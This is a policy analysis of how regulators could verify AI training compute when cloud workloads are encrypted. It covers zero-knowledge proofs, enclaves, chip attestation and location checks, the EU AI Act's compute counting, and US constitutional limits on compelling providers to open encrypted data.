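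Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to reduce the work by proving only random samples. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, dataset and starting weights. The GPUs then hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step, while taps hash the traffic between servers. An auditor can pick any step. The developer reloads the weights from that step, repeats it, and produces a proof that randomly chosen values are correct and match the published hashes. With 4,605 values, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of them is

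0.99^4605 ≈ 10^−20.

The developer would produce three types of proof. The first covers the initial training step, run on data the auditor chooses at random, and links the published design to real computation. The second covers steps the auditor samples during the run. The third enforces a limit the developer declared in advance. For a compute threshold, each proof adds the step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is still below the limit.

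They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a $100 million run for a 405-billion-parameter model. Most of the added cost comes from making the GPUs produce identical results when the developer repeats a step. The estimate relies on tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s and could be too low. For one operation, the backward pass through attention, they report a slowdown of 23 to 82 per cent that grows with the length of the text.

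Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months if researchers make coordinated progress on 13 open problems. They think the riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has done. VeriLoRA already proves a backward pass for fine-tuning, so they presumably mean a proof that uses the GPUs' own arithmetic. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs across several data centres, all of which matter for current frontier models.

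### Opening the records

The checks differ in how much they require an operator to open.

| Check | What the operator supplies | What it proves | Must the operator open records? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested job | Training inside enclaves, under an agreed program | Compute total, or a fact about the data, for one run | No | Chips on sale; no published frontier run |
| Snapshots and re-runs | Transcripts, and chips for inspection | The run behind a saved hash followed the rules | Yes, on a trusted cluster | Design; forgery unsolved |
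| FlexHEG | Training on chips with a secure processor | The run stayed within enforced limits | No | Early prototype |
| Network taps | Saved traffic, code, data and keys | Declared work explains the traffic | Yes, in a sealed facility | Design; key parts missing |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Hashes during training, proofs on request | Sampled steps are correct and the total is below a limit | No, but it must keep them | Design; 13 open problems |

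Encryption mainly obstructs checks on content. Under homomorphic encryption or multiparty computation, a chip's memory would hold only ciphertexts or random-looking shares. Shavit's firmware could still hash them, but inspectors could not check the training data until someone supplied the keys or combined the shares. The data centre's operator may be unable to do either, because only the tenant can read the work.

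Checks on the quantity of compute don't require readable records, because they use only the number of chips and their hours of use. An external power meter can also measure quantity, but much less precisely.

Combining the two kinds of check is more useful when an operator refuses to open its records. Shavit compares this refusal to not cooperating with a financial audit, which is itself an indication of guilt. The comparison is strongest when a chip or tap has already saved a hash, because the operator then can't claim that nothing ran. The operator must also have agreed beforehand to keep the records.

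If an operator refuses to open its records, the verifier cannot tell what the chips were doing, but it can calculate the most training they could have done. Reaching the EU threshold in 90 days takes at least 1,300 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, so unopened records that cover only 500 H100s cannot hide such a run. If the records cover 5,000, the verifier could reasonably assume the site may have crossed the threshold until the operator shows otherwise.

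Honest operators will sometimes fail too, because disks break, staff lose keys, and chips occasionally make unnoticed errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing such errors from cheating as an open question. An agreement could set a tolerance in advance. If honest operators failed to open 1 per cent of their records, the chance of one failing at least 10 out of 100 random requests by accident would be less than one in ten million.

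### Trust in the chip maker

Every attested report relies on the company that put the signing key in the chip. A manufacturer that misused its keys or certificates could make false reports look genuine. Shavit also notes that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation.

Attestation is therefore better evidence about a tenant, which normally never touches the machines, than about an operator, which has them in its own building for years. Shavit proposes inspecting a sample of chips afterwards, since most physical attacks leave damage that would be nearly impossible to hide. Ansari similarly argues that governance hardware only needs to make tampering evident, as IAEA safeguards do, not impossible.

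A domestic regulator can probably accept Nvidia's signature, especially if it can inspect the company. Rival states have more reason to refuse. A Chinese inspector checking an American developer would have to rely on an American company, and an American inspector would have the same problem with Huawei's chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that an international agreement cannot depend on any single firm's supply chain.

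Petrie and colleagues think that rivals could still share a chip if its design were open source, all parties monitored the supply chain, and several of them had to approve each update. Shavit reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had already agreed by 2023 to adopt Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips. But an open design does not prove that the factory followed it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years, plus the time countries would need to agree on the hardware first.

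Network taps could avoid the dispute. Each side could attach its own hashing device to a copy of the same light signal and compare the results, so neither would have to trust the other's electronics. The splitters that copy the signal contain no software, and both sides could take them apart. This seems more realistic for rival states than a shared chip, although the sealed facility would still need computers that both sides accept, or two sets that check each other.

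Chip makers may resist the stronger designs. In August 2025, Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). That objection applies directly to FlexHEG, which can block a chip from working, but much less to attestation, which Nvidia already sells as a security feature.

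### What chip makers and lawmakers had adopted by late 2026

The most visible recent progress has been in checking where chips are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies a chip's identity and location for US export control audits. The tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the world's stock. Nvidia made the announcement as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, prepared to answer questions in Congress about how its chips had reached China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

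A wider bill, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in Congress in May 2025 and would require a way to verify the location of exported advanced chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose periodic audits instead of electronic checks. Owners could then move chips before inspectors arrived, unless the audits were random or at short notice. In mid-November, negotiators were still deciding whether to include the measure in the annual defence bill.

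The strictest option in the bill is a ping, in which a trusted server typically sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

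The Commerce Department also acted on its own, releasing an interim final rule in November to close a loophole in its controls on AI chips (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Nvidia separately committed to applying the department's new rules on remote access to chips worldwide.

Location checks would help a verifier keep an accurate list of chips, which all the schemes above require, but they don't show what a chip computes. Compute laws still rely on developers' own figures for that. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take chip firms 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If firms started at the end of 2026, metering would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

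## What the law can require when the provider cannot read the work

Encryption can raise the FLOP total a provider would calculate from its billing records without making the finished model more capable. A regulator therefore has to decide whose count to use, and also what to demand from a cloud company that holds only encrypted data. In the United States, it can probably demand usage figures but not the data itself. The developer can still read its own work, so some rules and proposals apply to the developer instead.

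### Counting the operations

The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* give developers two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based method is ordinary compute accounting, which multiplies the number of chips by time, peak speed and utilisation. For large, dense language models, the architecture-based method counts six operations per parameter for each training token. Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent, and the Commission expects them to document their assumptions.

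Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The architecture-based estimate is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The hardware-based method gives the same total if the run uses 3,440 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. Inside enclaves, the run might take 1.13 times as long, or 102 days. If the developer still assumes 34 per cent utilisation, the hardware-based estimate rises to 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

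| Protection | Overhead factor | Architecture-based estimate | Hardware-based estimate at 34% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Enclave, as measured on one server | 1.13 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Enclave, allowance for many servers | 3 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Multiparty computation | 1,000 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^27 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 100,000 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^29 |

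For enclaves, the higher figure is a mistake because the chips spend most of the extra time waiting. True utilisation falls to about 30 per cent, which brings the total back to 9 × 10^24. A developer could easily miss this, because Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode did not change the share of time the GPUs were busy. On one server, however, the error is well within the 30 per cent margin. The choice of utilisation rate matters more, since the 50 per cent the Commission assumes in its worked examples would put even the unprotected run at 1.3 × 10^25.

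Under the two cryptographic techniques, the chips actually perform the extra operations, and the Commission has not addressed whether these count as training compute. It asks developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, especially compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Encrypted arithmetic updates the parameters, which is a reason to count it. But the encryption adds nothing to the model's capabilities, and the Commission lets developers leave out a comparable overhead, recomputing intermediate values to save memory.

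It is more sensible to read the AI Act as leaving out the extra operations that encryption adds. If they counted, a 100,000-fold overhead would push a model trained with only 10^20 FLOP over the threshold. The Commission's guidelines include training compute estimates for eight small models, most with one to four billion parameters, and even the lowest is 750 times 10^20 FLOP. A very literal reading would count too few operations, because homomorphic encryption works mainly with integers and the AI Act counts floating-point operations. The Commission could settle both points by defining the total as the operations the same training would need without protection.

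Proving that total is harder, because the provider knows only the chips and hours, not the parameters and tokens. Suppose the provider's records imply 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer replies that the run used only 9 × 10^24 FLOP but took three times as long because of enclaves. The provider cannot check this, and published measurements of the slowdown don't settle it because none seems to cover more than one server. A regulator could presume that the provider's figure is right until the developer supports a lower one with training records or an attested count.

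### Usage figures and encrypted data under US law

To make that comparison, a regulator needs the provider's records. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that the US government can probably require providers to report objective usage figures, but that forcing them to open encrypted data would raise serious constitutional problems. The paper, a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, relies largely on cases about phones, email and child abuse images because courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects encrypted data in the cloud.

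The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but it generally does not protect information that people voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this rule to the phone numbers a person dials, as distinct from what the person says on the call. Lu compares the number of chips rented and hours used to the dialled numbers, because providers already record chips and hours for business reasons.

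Providers could also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts allow the government to require commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. A report of how much compute a customer used would probably qualify. A report on whether the customer's model could help hackers might not, because the provider would have to judge a model it may be unable to inspect.

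Data that a customer has encrypted is more like the content of a phone call. The Supreme Court has given digital records more protection in recent cases, notably *Riley* (2014) on searching phones and *Carpenter* (2018) on phone location records. Lu argues that customers who encrypt their work have an even stronger claim to protection, because they have deliberately shut others out.

Having the provider do the searching would not necessarily avoid the problem. If a law made a provider examine data it would otherwise never look at, a court might treat the provider as the government's agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Google was not an agent when it found child abuse images, because the law required it to report such images but not to look for them. A duty to report known training runs would therefore be legally safer than a duty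 to scan customers' work for them.

Two appeals courts have held that investigators needed a warrant to open files that software had flagged but none of the provider's employees had viewed, and two others have disagreed. Officials might therefore need a warrant to open a customer's data even after a workload classifier raises an alarm.

A law could also order providers to build a way around their own encryption. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but it got into the phone by other means before the courts resolved whether Apple had to comply. Lu argues that such an order would be compelled speech, since it would force cloud companies to write code that contradicts their privacy promises. A court would then ask whether the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks a backdoor into every customer's data would fail this test, because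 only a small fraction of that data could concern dangerous models and determined customers could add their own encryption.

### The case for stronger access

Several scholars whom Lu cites disagree with parts of this argument. Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a constitutional expectation of privacy, partly because decrypting a message is like translating one from a foreign language. Mark Bennett and Kyle Langvardt have argued that code which only performs a function is not protected speech. If courts accepted this view, the First Amendment objection to decryption tools would be much weaker.

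A customer might also consent to a search by contract. Courts disagree about whether accepting a company's terms of service counts as consent, but a federal court held in *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014) that it can if the terms make cooperation with law enforcement clear enough. The large cloud companies' current terms are not that clear. A business that negotiates a contract for thousands of chips would find it harder than an ordinary user to argue that it never read the terms. But if the government forces every provider to demand consent, that consent might not count as voluntary.

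Lu's argument also does not rule out targeted orders. The Fourth Amendment allows searches with a warrant, and Lu contrasts a general backdoor with an order to unlock one phone in a criminal investigation. But a warrant is of little use against a cloud company that holds only encrypted data. Investigators would have to demand the keys or training records from the customer, which is harder when the customer is abroad.

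Lu accepts that compute governance is less useful when regulators receive less information. The figures that raise the fewest privacy concerns may not be the best indicators of danger. This is the strongest argument for requiring more than usage reports.

### What customers would lose

Developers have practical reasons to encrypt their work. Training data can include medical and financial records, and a developer's weights and methods may be its most valuable trade secrets. The largest cloud companies also build AI models, so a customer may be renting from a competitor. Enclaves make it harder for a dishonest employee or a hacker to steal a model from the provider's machines, and a regulator worried about dangerous models should want that too.

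US export law already relies on encryption. Since 2016, sending or storing unclassified technical data abroad has not counted as an export if the data is end-to-end encrypted to set standards and the company does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that such data is exported only when the company gives a foreign person the means to read it.

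A ban on encrypted computing, or a general backdoor, would expose every customer's work in order to catch a few of them. A regulator can avoid this by exempting small customers. Even with H100s running at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a customer needs about 650 of them for 90 days to reach the EU threshold, so letting those who rent far fewer keep their work private would not weaken a rule about frontier training.

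### The US rule on cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud infrastructure companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could aid cyberattacks (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). A report would have covered the training run and the customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Encryption hides none of these details, but it does hide what the model can do, which the provider would have needed to know to decide whether to report.

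The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, called the proposal overbroad and saw little evidence that it would work. The think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), doubted that it would stop a capable state group such as Volt Typhoon, Chinese hackers who had used valid accounts. Every identity check has this weakness, whether or not the customer encrypts anything.

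The Commerce Department's proposed "know your customer" rule for cloud providers appears never to have taken effect. It rested on two executive orders, one of them Biden's rescinded 2023 order on AI. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. In June 2026, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, was still calling on Congress to make cloud companies check their customers.

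The government has instead put customer checks into its export controls on chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires buyers of certain chips licensed for China to screen out unauthorised remote users. The bureau went further in November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has, since the 19th, required exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The bureau had treated rented computing power as outside its export rules since 2009, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

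"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the limit. At 34 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a fifth of the EU threshold. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

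Encryption does little to weaken this rule, because a data centre can apply it by counting chips and checking who owns the customer. A customer that used cryptographic protection would need more chips for the same work and reach the limit sooner. Encryption does make it harder to apply the rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. The exemption depends on what the chips are doing, which a data centre cannot confirm by inspecting encrypted work. The data centre would have to rely on the customer's word and on outside signals such as power use and network traffic.

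The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau direct authority over remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The think tank IAPS warns in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version covers only rented infrastructure, so a customer could avoid it by training on a managed platform. Covering managed platforms would also help with overseeing encrypted work, because the provider supplies the training software and would probably know that a customer was training a model even if it could not read the data.

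### Going to the developer

The EU's powers avoid much of the problem because they apply to the company that offers the model, which the AI Act calls the "provider". Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from these companies, evaluate their models, require them to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine them. A developer that trained in an enclave still has its own records and the finished model, so it cannot refuse because the cloud company's copy is encrypted. The Commission must protect trade secrets in what it receives.

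These powers also make the FLOP count less decisive. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, so a developer that undercounts its compute could still face the stricter duties. Companies that do not follow an approved code of practice may receive more requests for information and access. The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, also encourages developers to cooperate informally during training.

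Two gaps remain. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties apply only to companies that put a model on the EU market or plan to, so the Commission might never learn of a developer that secretly trained a model for its own use elsewhere.

Evaluators inside laboratories could examine a run before the model exists. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which would itself be covered, proposed a US law that would place such evaluators in frontier companies, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. An evaluator with access to the code, data and training schedule could compare them with the developer's compute total, so encryption in the cloud would not matter. But evaluators can go only to companies the regulator already knows about. Finding an unknown developer still depends on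 chip sales, data centre searches and providers' customer records.

### Choosing between the options

| Option | Who supplies the evidence | Effect of encryption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage reports | Compute provider | Can inflate the total | Do not show what the chips did |
| Declaration of purpose | Customer | Prevents a check against code and data | Customer may lie |
| Attested claim as a condition of large contracts | Customer's enclaves | Enclaves make the claim possible | No agreed counting program; relies on the chip maker |
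| On-site evaluators | Developer | Little or none | Reach only known developers |

Usage reports are the easiest requirement to introduce and, on Lu's analysis, the most likely to survive a challenge in US courts. If each provider reported every customer using more than a set number of chips, the regulator could add up a customer's use across providers.

A declaration of purpose makes the customer responsible for stating what the computation is for. If false declarations were an offence, prosecutors could use power or traffic records to show that a customer had lied, without establishing exactly what model it trained. The provider would only pass on the declaration, so it would not have to make the kind of judgement that Lu thinks is vulnerable under the First Amendment.

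Attested claims suit the few customers whose usage could reach a threshold and who want to keep their work private. The provider would supply the chips only if the customer agreed to produce a signed compute total, and could end the contract if none arrived. Lu expects that technology revealing only whether a customer complies would reduce both the burden on providers and the pressure for backdoors. This contract condition would be premature today because regulators and chip makers have not yet agreed on a counting program. Until they do, a regulator could let large customers choose between providing an attested total and having an independent auditor inspect their training records.

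On-site evaluators provide the most information but are also the most intrusive, because they would see a company's unreleased models and training methods. A law requiring them would need strict confidentiality rules and limits on evaluators moving to competitors. This access is easier to justify for the few companies that train frontier models than for every customer that rents a large cluster.
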